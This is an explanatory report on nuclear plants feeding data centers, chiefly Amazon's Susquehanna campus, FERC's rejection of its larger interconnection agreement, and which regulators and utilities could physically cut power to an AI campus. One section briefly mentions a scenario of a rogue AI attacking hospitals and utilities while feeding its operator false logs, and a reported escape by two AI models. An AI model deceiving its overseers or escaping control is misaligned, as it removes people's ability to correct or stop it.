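# Nuclear Plants Co-Located with Data Centers and Regulators' Power to Stop Them

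## How a nuclear plant supplies a data center, and who can stop what

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and their cooling equipment. The largest ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of their owners have turned to nuclear plants for power. Amazon has a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has contracted to buy the output of Crane, a closed reactor in the same state whose owner committed to restarting it.

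Data centers' demand for electricity explains the interest in co-locating them with nuclear plants. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report for the US Congress, cites a federal study that estimated that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 4.7% of all US electricity. The study projected that their share would be between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. Roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computing equipment, and cooling typically takes another 40%.

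A reactor runs under a federal license, and a federal agency can order it to stop, but the computers it powers need no such license. Where the wires run and which agency has authority over each part of them determine whether the government can switch off an AI campus fed by a reactor more easily than one fed by the general grid.

### From the reactor to the grid

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat. In a boiling-water reactor, a common design, that heat boils water, and the steam drives turbines that drive generators. Apart from the source of the heat, such a plant works much like one that burns fossil fuel, according to the *Full-Text Glossary* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. One reactor with its turbine and generator makes up a unit. Susquehanna has two units of 1,260 megawatts (MW) each.

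Power from the generator passes through a transformer, which raises its voltage, and into a switchyard, a fenced area of breakers and switches where the plant's output joins several outgoing lines. The point of interconnection, where the plant's equipment meets the public transmission system, is in or near the switchyard. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and most businesses. The plant uses some of the generator's output to run its own pumps, controls and safety equipment.

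### Four ways to attach a data center

Most data centers buy power from the local utility rather than from a particular plant, and they receive the same mix as everyone else on its lines. A data center owner who wants nuclear supply can choose from four arrangements.

A data center campus can sit behind the meter, meaning that it takes power from the plant's electrical system before that power reaches the metered connection to the grid. The industry calls such a customer co-located load. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), a ruling about Susquehanna, uses the term for a customer physically connected on the plant's side of the point of interconnection. The plant stays connected to the grid and sells the rest of its output there.

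Plant owners and utilities have disagreed about how separate such a campus is from the grid. Constellation, a company that owns nuclear plants, complained to FERC in November 2024 that the regional grid operator had no rules for what it called fully isolated co-located load, according to JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*. Two utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, had already argued in the Susquehanna case that a nuclear plant cannot be "islanded", or run cut off from the grid, so a customer who depends on the plant also benefits from the grid. The official who monitors the regional market called full isolation an "illusion". PPL Electric Utilities, which owns the lines at Susquehanna, told FERC that under the agreement then in force, if a unit tripped, power could flow backward from the public lines, through the plant's equipment, and on to the data center without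 notice. The utilities have the stronger argument about the physical connection, because a cable that reaches the plant also reaches the grid unless a breaker opens somewhere between them. That does not settle whether the campus should pay for the connection.

A campus next to the plant can also take its power in front of the meter. Its line then runs from the public transmission system, perhaps from a substation near the reactor. Being close shortens the line but gives the campus no physical claim on the reactor's output. Electrically, the campus is like any other large grid customer, and other plants on the system can supply it when the reactor stops.

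Under a power purchase agreement, the distance between the plant and the data center hardly matters. The data center's owner signs a long-term contract for a plant's output. The plant feeds its power into the public system, and the campus draws its own supply from that system under a separate deal, as Lawson and colleagues describe. The campus's electricity therefore comes from all the plants on the system, not only the one under contract. Microsoft's arrangement with Crane is an agreement of this kind. A campus next to a plant can also have such a contract, so one site may combine a front-of-the-meter connection with a purchase agreement.

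The last arrangement is the off-grid campus, where a plant and a data center form a small power system with no connection to the public grid. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the DATA Act, a bill that would exempt fully off-grid suppliers from the Federal Power Act and Department of Energy regulations, according to the National Law Review. This is the hardest arrangement to build with a reactor because of cooling, as explained below.

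Lawson and colleagues use "behind the meter" more broadly, for any campus that supplies its own power, whether or not it is connected to the grid. Most such supply is still only planned. They cite an industry database in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would use it, but only 2 gigawatts, or 2.2% of what developers had announced, was running by mid-2026. Natural gas leads proposals for new on-site generation by a wide margin, followed by nuclear power and fuel cells.

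### Trips, decay heat and offsite power

A trip is the rapid shutdown, automatic or manual, of a reactor or generator. Engineers also call a reactor trip a "scram". Control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction, the turbine loses its steam, and the unit stops making electricity.

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after shutdown because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay, whatever the position of the control rods. This decay heat starts at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power, so a reactor that was running at 1,000 MW still produces 70 MW immediately after shutdown, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, gives a similar starting figure and adds that it falls below 1% within a day. These percentages refer to the reactor's heat output, which is about three times its electrical output, so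 a unit of Susquehanna's size would begin its shutdown with something like 260 MW of heat to remove.

Pumps carry away the heat a reactor still produces after it shuts down, and most of them need electricity when the unit is no longer generating any. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, the unit's own generator feeds the safety equipment while the unit runs. After a trip, that equipment switches automatically to offsite power from the grid. If the grid has also failed, the plant's electrical system detects the low voltage, opens its supply breakers, disconnects nonessential loads, starts the emergency diesel generators and reconnects the equipment needed to keep the reactor stable. If the diesels also fail, the plant is in a station blackout. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power(less) Plants* says the grid can run all the plant's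 cooling equipment, the backup supply can run only the emergency equipment, and the batteries can run a single cooling system for a few hours.

Federal design rules therefore require both an onsite and an offsite power supply. Under the NRC's plan for reviewing plant designs, the offsite supply must include at least two physically independent circuits. In July 1977, lightning struck the switchyard of Indian Point 3, near New York City, and the reactor shut down and lost offsite power at the same time. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Loss of the Electric Power Grid*, grid instability during the blackout of August 14, 2003, caused protective circuits to shut down reactors across the Northeast, and diesel generators and other onsite sources ran their essential safety systems. By 2 p.m. the next day, six of those reactors had offsite power again, while others were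 still relying on backup.

Opening the breakers between the whole site and the grid would not by itself cut off a data center behind the plant's meter, because the cable between the plant and the campus would stay connected. It would also take away the plant's preferred source of power for cooling. A safe cutoff has to open only the circuits that feed the computers and leave the plant's own supply connected. An off-grid reactor is difficult for a related reason, since a conventional plant without a grid connection would lack one of the two power supplies that the design rules require.

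### Why a government might want to cut the power

The reason most often given is loss of control, when people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a system on identifiable hardware that breaks into hospitals and utilities while feeding its operator false logs. They treat disconnection from the grid as the last of six responses, after measures such as revoking the system's credentials or having the data center's operator shut the facility, because it is the costliest and least precise. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully disconnect a data center quickly. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now in Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order an AI company to shut down a system after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel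 Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed an escape by two of its models. The bill counts an incident as serious if it involves a loss of control, or unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill contains nothing about electricity.

A government that did want to use electricity as a means of control could stop the reactor or de-energize the computers, two acts that public discussion tends to conflate. Stopping a reactor means ending its chain reaction. De-energizing computers means interrupting every source that feeds them, including the backup generators that most data centers keep on site. Either can happen without the other. A campus in front of the meter can keep computing on grid power after the adjacent reactor has tripped, and Colgan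 and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. A plant on the grid can likewise lose a data center as a customer and keep selling power elsewhere.

Suddenly cutting power to a large data center campus makes voltage and frequency on the grid rise. Sudden losses of load have done this in Virginia and Texas, and in May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes US grid reliability standards, told grid operators to take precautions against damage to equipment. An orderly cut would therefore have to be coordinated with the grid operator, even where the legal authority was clear.

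### Who controls what

The Federal Power Act of 1935 sets the main division of authority between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. The states regulate retail sales, in which the buyer uses the power, along with local distribution and most decisions about where to build plants. The buyer's size does not affect this division. According to the law firm Pillsbury, regulators have long treated steel mills and refineries as retail customers under state oversight, and they treated data centers the same way.

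FERC regulates co-location mainly through the power plant. Since 2003 it has required standard agreements for connecting generators larger than 20 MW to the transmission system, and the parties must file any departure from the standard form with FERC and justify it. The parties to Susquehanna's agreement are the plant, the transmission owner and the grid operator. FERC can accept or reject the agreement's terms. This gives it a say in whether a plant may serve a data center campus under a proposed arrangement, but not the power to disconnect the campus at a given moment. FERC's authority also does not cover most of Texas, where the grid does not exchange power with neighboring states.

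Whether federal or state regulators have authority over behind-the-meter arrangements is unsettled. Constellation and another plant owner, Vistra, told FERC that Susquehanna's sales to its data center were a state matter because the electricity neither came from the interstate grid nor entered it. In December 2025 FERC ordered new co-location rules for the region but declined to decide who has jurisdiction over connecting the retail customers in these arrangements. Two Senate bills would give FERC clear authority over connecting large loads. Until Congress or the courts settle the question, a regulator who tried to regulate the cable between a plant and a data center could expect a challenge to their jurisdiction before anyone considered the merits of the regulation.

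A state utility commission approves retail rates and oversees the local utility's duty to serve its customers. State law also determines whether a customer may bypass that utility and buy directly from a plant. Those laws vary, and few legislators had data centers in mind when they wrote them, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Will the Trump Administration Clear a Path Through the FERC Regulatory Thicket* (2025). States can also halt construction. In July 2026 New York paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year, and in August the governor of Texas ordered a pause on development pending an audit. Both measures concern future projects. A 2025 Texas law goes further and lets the grid operator disconnect data centers during a grid crisis, but it covers only large customers connected after December 31, 2025.

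The NRC licenses and inspects the nuclear plant and can order the reactor shut down, immediately if safety requires it. It has no authority over how customers use the electricity, so a shutdown order would not require a data center to turn off any servers.

PJM operates the power market and the transmission system, but does not own the lines, in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. It studies new connections, balances supply against demand from minute to minute, and directs utilities in an emergency. To keep the grid from collapsing, grid operators sometimes order customers cut off, and some cuts happen automatically. The NRC manual gives the Florida grid's procedures as an example. The first step is to cut nonessential use at the power companies' own plants, and the last is rotating blackouts. Relays automatically drop 10% of all load if the grid's frequency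 falls from its normal 60 hertz to 59.3. Under these procedures, operators do not count nuclear plants' offsite power as load to shed.

The transmission owner controls the lines and breakers that link a plant to the rest of the system. At Susquehanna, this is PPL Electric Utilities. If a data center is in front of the meter, the transmission owner or the local utility can physically disconnect it. But the transmission owner's equipment ends at the point of interconnection. A 2023 version of the Susquehanna agreement required the plant, not PPL, to install the protection that disconnects the data center when the plant loses its generation. An official who wanted to cut off a data center behind the meter would therefore probably need the cooperation of the plant or the data center itself.

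The US Department of Energy (DOE) holds the broadest emergency power over electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy issue temporary orders on how the electricity system operates during war, sudden jumps in demand, or shortages of power, fuel or facilities. It also covers "other causes", and how broadly that phrase applies matters a good deal for an AI emergency. Recent orders have been narrower. In May 2026, at PJM's request, DOE authorized PJM to direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort against blackouts. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported a further order in October that allowed large customers to be moved to backup power. Data centers moved to backup power under such orders stop drawing from the grid, but their computers keep running.

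## Susquehanna: how Amazon's campus was wired to the reactors

PJM told FERC that Susquehanna was the first case of a large data center taking power directly from an existing nuclear plant. The plant is in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. Talen Energy, which generates power for sale but has no utility territory, owns 90% of it. The customer is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Between 2021 and 2026, the campus went from a proposal to a behind-the-meter load and then began moving to the public grid, which changes who controls the breakers that could cut off the campus's power.

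### From a study to a sale

In April 2021 PJM filed an agreement to study, at the plant's expense, how the transmission system would respond if Susquehanna served large data centers from its own side of the point of interconnection. Early in 2023 PJM, PPL and the plant amended their interconnection service agreement to allow up to 150 MW of co-located load behind each of the plant's two units, for a total of 300 MW, or about 12% of its capacity. Nobody contested the amendment, and FERC accepted it in March 2023 through a routine staff letter, without a ruling from the commissioners.

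As the co-located load grew, Talen had to give up some of the plant's capacity interconnection rights. These rights limit how much power a plant can commit in PJM's capacity market, which pays plants to commit to being available when the region needs them. Power committed to a data center cannot also be committed to the grid. The agreement that PJM filed in June 2024 set Unit 1's rights at 1,099 MW, which is its full 1,260 MW less 148 MW for the co-located load and 13 MW for performance. Unit 2's rights were reduced only by the 13 MW for performance. On paper, at least, the campus's load was assigned entirely to Unit 1, and Talen could still commit nearly all of Unit 2's output to the grid.

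In March 2024, Talen sold the campus to AWS for $650 million and agreed to a long-term deal to supply it with power. World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* gives the size of the campus as 960 MW, which was the planned capacity and more than three times what the interconnection agreement allowed.

Three months after the sale, PJM asked FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW. PJM's studies had found that a transfer of that size would have no material effect on the transmission system. Anything larger would cause what PJM calls generation deliverability violations, meaning roughly that parts of the network could not carry generators' power to customers within safe limits without upgrades. Talen meanwhile proposed changes at the plant that would let it physically send 960 MW to the campus. If FERC had approved the agreement, a contract would have limited the campus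 to half of what its wires could eventually deliver. FERC rejected it in November 2024, finding that PJM had not shown why this plant needed special terms. The American Nuclear Society's *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* reported a second refusal in April 2025. The 300 MW agreement stayed in force.

### The isolation breaker

While a unit runs, its output splits inside the plant, with part going by cable to the campus and the rest through the switchyard to PPL's lines. When the unit trips, the computers keep drawing power. Unless something disconnects them, power flows backward from PPL's lines to supply them, as PPL had warned FERC, and a load PPL had never been able to see appears on its system.

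The 2023 agreement made the plant responsible for preventing this. Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), utility companies that opposed the larger agreement, asked whether the campus would separate automatically and which equipment would disconnect it. Talen answered in October 2024 that when the plant loses generation, its protection scheme sends redundant signals to an isolation breaker. Without that redundancy, a single failed relay or wire could leave the breaker closed. Once the breaker opens, no power can flow from the grid to the campus, which then has only its own batteries and generators. The plant stays connected to the grid.

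So the site had a breaker that could cut power to the computers without affecting the reactor's offsite power, as a safe cutoff requires. But the scheme responded only to a loss of generation. FERC's order describes no way for PPL, PJM or a government to open the breaker from outside. Plant operators can normally open this kind of breaker by hand, so an official could have asked Talen to do it, or ordered it to if a law allowed.

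PJM described the trigger as a loss of output from the plant, which could mean one unit or both. PPL warned about a single unit tripping. PJM's proposed rules on backup power also make little sense unless one unit's trip disconnects whatever part of the campus it feeds.

The larger agreement that FERC rejected would have added terms covering failures of the scheme. Talen would have had to report equipment malfunctions and provide records of trips on request. Any flow from the grid to the campus would have put the plant in breach, and PJM could have referred the matter to the market monitor or to FERC. None of these remedies would have stopped the flow while it was happening.

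PJM also expected that it might have no contract with the operator of the campus's high-voltage equipment, so it asked for that operator's contact details and made the plant responsible for any violation the operator caused. Without such a contract, PJM could have contacted the operator in an emergency but would have had contractual power only over the plant.

### The November 2023 outage

In November 2023, four months before Amazon bought the campus, one of Susquehanna's two units had an unplanned outage. Exelon and AEP told FERC in June 2024 that apparently nobody had dropped any load, which suggested that the campus had relied on the grid. Talen confirmed in October 2024 that the outage had inadvertently caused the campus to draw grid power for several hours, when Talen had intended it to draw from the other unit.

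Talen paid PPL the applicable charges for the service. It then changed the configuration, added equipment and developed other protective measures with PPL. According to FERC, Talen said these changes ensured the campus could not accidentally draw power from the grid again.

The agreement requiring the plant to block such flows had been in effect since January 2023, ten months before the equipment failed to block them. This is the only real trip in the FERC case, and it is evidence against relying on a reactor shutdown to stop the computers, because the campus kept drawing power after a unit stopped. If the transfer had gone as Talen intended, the campus would also have kept running, on the second reactor. To cut its power, an official would have had to stop both units, and the breaker would still have had to open.

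It is harder to judge how much the later changes helped. PPL helped develop them and had its own reasons to want them, which is some reassurance. But the company that claimed the problem could not recur was then asking for permission to expand the connection, and FERC's order mentions no later trip that tested the new equipment.

### Why the second unit could not take over by itself

Using one reactor to back up the other mattered outside the plant because Talen had already sold the second unit's availability to the grid.

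Suppose the campus draws 480 MW from Unit 1. Ignoring the plant's own electricity use, the grid then receives 780 MW from Unit 1 and 1,260 MW from Unit 2. If Unit 1 trips and the isolation breaker opens, the grid loses 780 MW. If Unit 2 instead supplies the campus at once, the grid loses 1,260 MW, the same amount it would lose if the campus drew its 480 MW from PPL's lines. Backup from the second reactor therefore has the same effect on everyone else on the system as backup from the grid, a point Exelon and AEP made to FERC.

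PJM addressed this in the 2024 agreement by forbidding automatic transfer. Talen could not install relays, automated systems or any other equipment that would let the backup unit start feeding the campus when the primary unit was lost. Before a transfer, Talen would have to coordinate with PJM and PPL and get PJM's authorization, whether the outage was planned or not. In some conditions it would also have to buy replacement capacity first. Exelon and AEP doubted that anyone could arrange such a purchase instantly, and for an unplanned trip they were surely right.

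PJM had set out the procedure in its general guidance on co-located load, which FERC quotes. The owner files an outage request for the backup unit and marks the cause as "co-located load", even though the reactor is running normally. PJM then assesses whether the region can spare the power. If PJM refuses, the owner may not claim an outage or divert the power. An owner could face financial charges if its unit falls short of its commitments to the grid.

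Under these rules, a trip of the campus's own unit would have left the campus without nuclear power until PJM agreed to restore it. This approval requirement is useful to anyone who wants the computers to stay off, but PJM designed it for another purpose. PJM would have judged each request by the needs of the power system and had promised to apply its outage process without discrimination. On a mild night with plenty of spare generation, it would have had no obvious reason to refuse.

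The rule also never became part of the plant's agreement, because FERC rejected the amendment that contained it. Exelon and AEP noted that the earlier versions mentioned neither backup generation nor any ban on automatic transfer. That left only PJM's guidance, which FERC stressed it had never approved. If Talen had wired the second unit to take over automatically after 2024, PJM would have had a weaker case against it than the proposal's detailed language suggests.

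### Whether the campus was isolated

Everyone in the case accepted that the campus should not take energy from the grid, but they disagreed about whether a campus attached to a nuclear plant could be entirely independent of the grid.

Constellation, which wanted to make similar deals at its own plants, said that relays solved the problem. A special-purpose relay scheme can disconnect the load when its generator trips, leaving the campus with only its own independent backup. The reactor's generator stays synchronized with the grid, turning in step with every other generator on the system, as the rules for nuclear plants require. PJM and PPL had reviewed the details of Susquehanna's scheme, but Constellation conceded that its own engineer had not, and neither had the engineer for Exelon and AEP.

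The market monitor used the word "illusion" partly because, in its view, the campus would use the grid every minute it ran, not only after a trip. It would rely on ancillary services, which keep frequency and voltage steady, hold generators in reserve, and restart the system after a blackout. An engineer for Exelon and AEP gave the example that a data center's demand moves up and down, but nuclear units typically do not adjust their output to follow it, so other plants on the grid have to adjust theirs. The monitor also argued that the new safeguards in the 2024 agreement, by spelling out what would happen in a trip, made it clearer that the campus and the grid were connected.

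Constellation replied that if anyone used these services, it was the generator, which would need them with or without a data center. It added that FERC had chosen not to charge generators for them. At a Maryland hearing in September 2024, however, PJM said that co-located load in any configuration is synchronized with the transmission system, and benefits from that system, while it consumes power. Exelon and AEP told FERC that if the campus really did not use the grid, it should disconnect and end the dispute.

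Constellation and the monitor were mostly addressing different questions. Constellation was right that relays, if they work, can prevent the grid from feeding the campus after a trip. But relays cannot remove the campus's dependence on a stable grid while the reactor is running, and on that question the monitor had the stronger argument. Dependence on the grid matters more for cost-sharing, while the relays matter more for a cutoff, which works only if the computers stop receiving energy from any source.

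Exelon and AEP also objected to how often the automatic scheme would have to work over decades. Engineers usually use such schemes temporarily while they build something more robust, and grid operators normally drop load only as a last resort. At Susquehanna the scheme would have been permanent, and dropping the campus would have been the routine response to an ordinary trip. The November 2023 outage lent the objection some support.

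### Cutting off the campus behind the meter

Anyone who wanted to cut off the campus while it was behind the meter would have had to go through Talen. The most precise method was for the plant's staff to open the isolation breaker while the reactor kept running. Unit 1 could then have sent the campus's share to PPL's lines, up to the lines' capacity, without affecting the reactor's cooling supply. Talen could have done this in minutes if it was willing, but it had a long-term contract to keep the power flowing. If it refused, an official would have needed a legal order that bound the plant, as well as people on site to see that its staff complied.

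While the campus was behind the meter, stopping the reactor could have cut off its power indirectly, because the protection scheme was designed to disconnect the campus when the reactor stopped generating. This would have worked only if the breaker opened, which did not happen in time in 2023, and if nobody connected the campus to the other unit. It would also have taken more than 1,000 MW off the grid to remove a load of at most 300 MW.

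PPL could open its own breakers and separate the whole site from the public system. A large nuclear unit that suddenly lost its grid connection would probably trip, and the loss of generation would then trigger the isolation breaker. This is the worst way to reach the same result, because both reactors would also lose their offsite power.

### The 2025 contract

On June 11, 2025, two months after FERC's second refusal, Talen announced that it would supply Amazon through the public grid. According to Talen Energy's annual report for 2025, the amended power purchase agreement expands the earlier 960 MW contract and will eventually replace it. At full volume, Talen will provide 1,920 MW through 2042, with options to extend. Deliveries will rise in stages and should reach that volume no later than 2032, possibly much sooner. The contract sets minimum commitments and a fixed price, and Talen valued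 it at about $18 billion over 17 years.

The new quantity is about 76% of the plant's capacity and well over the output of either unit. If Amazon took all of it around the clock, it would use about 16.8 terawatt-hours a year. Talen produced about 17 terawatt-hours from Susquehanna in 2025, so the contract could cover nearly all the electricity the company generates there.

Even without FERC's objections, a direct connection would have suited such a large load badly, because one unit closes for refueling every spring. In 2026, Unit 1 was out from March 23 to May 4, according to Talen Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors. For those six weeks, the other unit could have supplied at most 1,260 MW, and only with permission under PJM's backup rules. Refueling one reactor doesn't affect the computers when they draw power from the public grid.

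Under the new arrangement described in Power Magazine, Talen becomes Amazon's licensed retail electricity supplier in Pennsylvania and buys power for it from the grid. The reactors send their output into PJM's system, and PPL delivers electricity to the campus as it would to any other large customer. The contract calls for carbon-free nuclear power, but that term now describes how the companies account for the supply, not its physical source.

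Talen said that the front-of-the-meter arrangement did not need FERC's approval, Utility Dive reported. FERC had been able to block the earlier expansion because the extra load required an amendment to the plant's interconnection agreement, but a retail customer on a utility's lines needs no such amendment. Moving the campus to the public side of the meter gave Talen and Amazon room for four times the 480 MW that FERC had refused, and FERC could no longer use the interconnection agreement to control the campus's growth.

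BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon* reports that the companies will also explore new small modular reactors in Pennsylvania and changes that would raise Susquehanna's output.

### The reconnection, and the position in late 2026

Putting the campus in front of the meter takes physical work as well as a new contract. Crews have to move the campus's supply from the plant's side of the point of interconnection to PPL's side and rearrange the transmission equipment around it. Until they do, the original 300 MW arrangement, with its isolation breaker, stays in place.

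The first announcements tied this work to the spring 2026 refueling outage. In its annual report, published early that year, Talen Energy said the transition would begin after transmission projects in spring 2026 and finish in spring 2027. The plant's refueling pattern may explain the extra year. If Susquehanna refuels one unit each spring, the equipment around the second unit would be easiest to work on during its 2027 outage.

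Unit 1's outage took place as planned, which gave crews the window Talen had chosen, but they may not have completed the first stage. The contract remained in force in November 2026, when Talen counted it among the agreements that secure 40% of its gross margin through 2036, according to Power Online's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026). On Talen's timetable, the campus is still changing from one power arrangement to another in December 2026, so anyone planning a cutoff today should assume that some of its computers may still take power from behind the meter.

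### Cutting off the campus in front of the meter

Once the campus is on PPL's lines, PPL can disconnect it by opening the breakers that feed it. The reactors would keep running, since they would still have offsite power and could send their output elsewhere. A campus of this size will probably have several feeds, and PPL would have to disconnect all of them in coordination with PJM. But the breakers belong to a regulated utility whose staff switch lines routinely, and nobody would need to enter a nuclear site or persuade its owner. This makes it physically much easier for an official to have the campus disconnected than under the earlier arrangement.

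The legal position does not improve as much. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully disconnect a data center quickly, and this applies to PPL's customers as much as to Talen's. PPL also has a duty to serve its customers, and would want a valid order before cutting off one that was paying its bills.

Closing the reactors would no longer shut down the computers. At the full contract quantity, an order that closed both units would take 2,520 MW from the grid and leave up to 1,920 MW of Amazon's demand in place. PJM would have to find the missing power elsewhere. If it could not, it might have to cut off customers, possibly including the campus. An official who closed the plant to stop the campus could therefore cause a regional shortage while the servers kept running.

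Pressure on Talen would achieve little more, because Talen arranges and sells the electricity as the retail supplier but does not operate the lines that carry it to Amazon. If Talen canceled the contract, Amazon would have to arrange a new supply and price, but the campus's circuits would stay live.

The contract also lets Talen deliver the power to Amazon sites in Pennsylvania outside Luzerne County. Opening PPL's breakers at Susquehanna would not affect those sites, and Amazon could continue to buy the plant's output for them. During the changeover, an official trying to cut power to the original campus would first have to learn from Talen and PPL which circuits each company feeds, because PPL's breakers will not cut off a building still connected on the reactor's side of the meter.

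## FERC's rejection of the larger Susquehanna agreement

On November 1, 2024, FERC voted 2–1 to reject the agreement that would have raised the Susquehanna campus's limit from 300 MW to 480 MW. Two of the five commissioners did not take part. The majority found that PJM, which had filed the agreement, had not justified giving one plant special terms. They did not find that a larger campus would endanger the grid, or that a nuclear plant is barred from serving a data center directly.

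### What PJM had to prove

PJM filed the agreement under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which lets utilities and grid operators propose rates and contract terms. FERC must reject terms that are unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and the filer carries the burden of proof.

That burden is heavier for a departure from FERC's standard connection agreement, which was introduced to stop transmission companies from favoring their own power plants and to replace slow case-by-case bargaining. A grid operator has to show that its changes are necessary, not just that they are as good as or better than the standard terms. FERC expects only a small number of "extraordinary" connections to qualify, because of specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors.

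In August 2024 FERC's staff asked PJM to explain why the Susquehanna terms met this test. PJM addressed each term, described the campus as the first pairing of an existing nuclear plant with a large data center, and asked FERC to approve the terms for this site only.

PJM's general guidance on co-located load undercut this answer. PJM had issued it that spring, after its members failed for almost two years to agree on rules. The majority identified six provisions in the Susquehanna agreement that mirrored the guidance, including the backup reactor's duties to the grid, the procedure for asking to use it, and the steps for enlarging the campus later. The majority reasoned that if PJM might offer the same terms to every similar plant, nothing unique about Susquehanna made them necessary. PJM also weakened its own case by explaining that it wrote two of the six provisions with other companies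 in mind, some of which had claimed that they could add data centers behind their meters without telling PJM.

FERC had reasoned the same way in 2006, when it rejected a special insurance term that a utility, MidAmerican, had offered to one wind farm, because MidAmerican should have offered the benefit to all its interconnection customers. Talen replied that favoritism was not a risk at Susquehanna, since PJM, PPL and the plant were unrelated companies. But a grid operator can treat similar customers differently without owning any of them, and other plant owners wanted deals like Talen's.

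The majority's reasoning is sound, but it does not apply to the increase itself. The 480 MW limit came from PJM's study of this site, which the majority did not dispute. FERC rejected the increase along with the rest of the filing because, under section 205, it can generally only accept or reject a filing as submitted.

### The $140 million dispute

Exelon and AEP argued that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year onto other customers. Talen complained that these "headline-grabbing" claims drew attention away from the narrow question before FERC.

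Their expert witnesses assumed a 480 MW campus with a 98% load factor, meaning its average use would be 98% of its maximum, and applied PPL's LP-5 retail tariff. The total included transmission, distribution, PPL's own surcharges, some services that PPL pays PJM for, and taxes. Such a campus would use about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so the $140 million estimate works out to roughly $34 per megawatt-hour, or 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The estimate covers the whole campus, but FERC had already allowed 300 MW, so the 180 MW in dispute accounts for a little over $50 million of it.

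Talen objected that the $140 million was what a utility would collect if the campus were an ordinary customer on its distribution lines. PPL had built nothing to deliver power to the campus, so it had no delivery costs to pass on to anyone else. At most, Talen argued, PPL had lost an opportunity to earn revenue, while Talen and its customer paid for their own equipment.

PPL, whose revenue was at issue, also rejected the estimate, telling FERC that it overstated the effect on PPL's customers and describing it as a hypothetical charge to a hypothetical customer. PPL was a party to the agreement and wanted FERC to approve it, but a utility has little reason to dismiss $140 million a year in revenue. Constellation questioned the motives of Exelon and AEP, saying they wanted to build more transmission equipment and recover the cost from their customers.

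Exelon and AEP answered that nobody had produced a better estimate. They argued that all customers share the cost of the grid, even when one customer's share is small. The campus did rely on the grid to keep voltage and frequency steady, so some charge was probably justified. But a full retail bill, including distribution, is a poor estimate of what that reliance costs, and Talen pointed out that Exelon and AEP had never priced the stabilizing services separately. The $140 million is better read as an upper limit on what PPL might have billed than as a cost that other customers would have borne.

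The parties also disagreed about what kind of customer the campus was. PJM offers two kinds of transmission service, network and point-to-point. PJM plans the system around a network customer's demand, and the customer pays according to its use at the local annual peak. A point-to-point customer reserves capacity between named places on the grid. The agreement stated that the campus was "not Network Load", and nobody had arranged point-to-point service for it. Exelon and AEP called this a new category of customer that used the grid without paying. They cited a 2020 case in which, by their account, FERC had refused to create such a category for Amtrak, the passenger railroad. PJM replied that it was only stating a fact, because no one had signed the campus up for network service, and that it had not prejudged whether the campus should pay for anything.

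This classification affects how easily officials could keep the data center offline, as well as the bill. Talen argued that the campus had no right to service from the grid, so after a reactor trip, an official who wanted the computers to stay off could have pointed out that Amazon had no claim to replacement power. Amazon would have a much better claim as a network customer, because PJM must plan to serve those customers.

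The majority wrote that the filing left "multiple important questions unresolved" but that they did not need to answer them because they had found PJM's justification inadequate. They did not rule on the $140 million, the grid services or the campus's classification.

### Phillips's dissent and Christie's answer

Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, thought the campus was exactly the kind of unusual connection FERC had left room for in its rules. He would have accepted the agreement and required PJM to report regularly on how it worked, including on backup service, while PJM's members developed general rules.

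Phillips based his reliability argument on PJM's finding that the system could handle 480 MW without upgrades, and on the agreement's safeguards, including its protection scheme and the plant's reporting duties. He wrote that FERC was rejecting protections that the transmission owner believed would improve reliability.

He also called the order a national security risk. He argued that there was a bipartisan consensus that the United States must keep its lead in AI, and that doing so would take an enormous investment in data centers, which need reliable electricity. He cited a White House memorandum on AI and national security issued eight days earlier.

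Commissioner Mark Christie, who formed the majority with Lindsay See, answered in a concurrence that the claims about reliability and national security were "simply unproven on this record". He was more worried that other companies would use an approval to justify similar agreements. He quoted the market monitor's warning that if every nuclear plant in PJM did the same, power would flow differently across a grid that utilities had built largely around those plants. Prices and emissions would also rise as costlier generators replaced nuclear power.

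Talen's experts answered the point about prices by arguing that if Amazon was going to build the data centers anyway, they would add the same demand to the region whether they connected to the plant or to the public grid. That argument is persuasive as long as Amazon could build as quickly on the grid, but Talen had also defended co-location as a way for customers to get power sooner.

Christie made the stronger argument on national security. The vote affected 180 MW at one site, and Talen said it could still develop the first phases of the campus, according to ENR's *FERC Rejects Grid Connection Pact for Amazon Pa. Data Centers*. Christie also stressed that FERC had rejected the filing without prejudice, so PJM could refile with a stronger case. Phillips was more persuasive on reliability. The majority replied that he had offered no details, but he had listed the safeguards the parties would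 lose.

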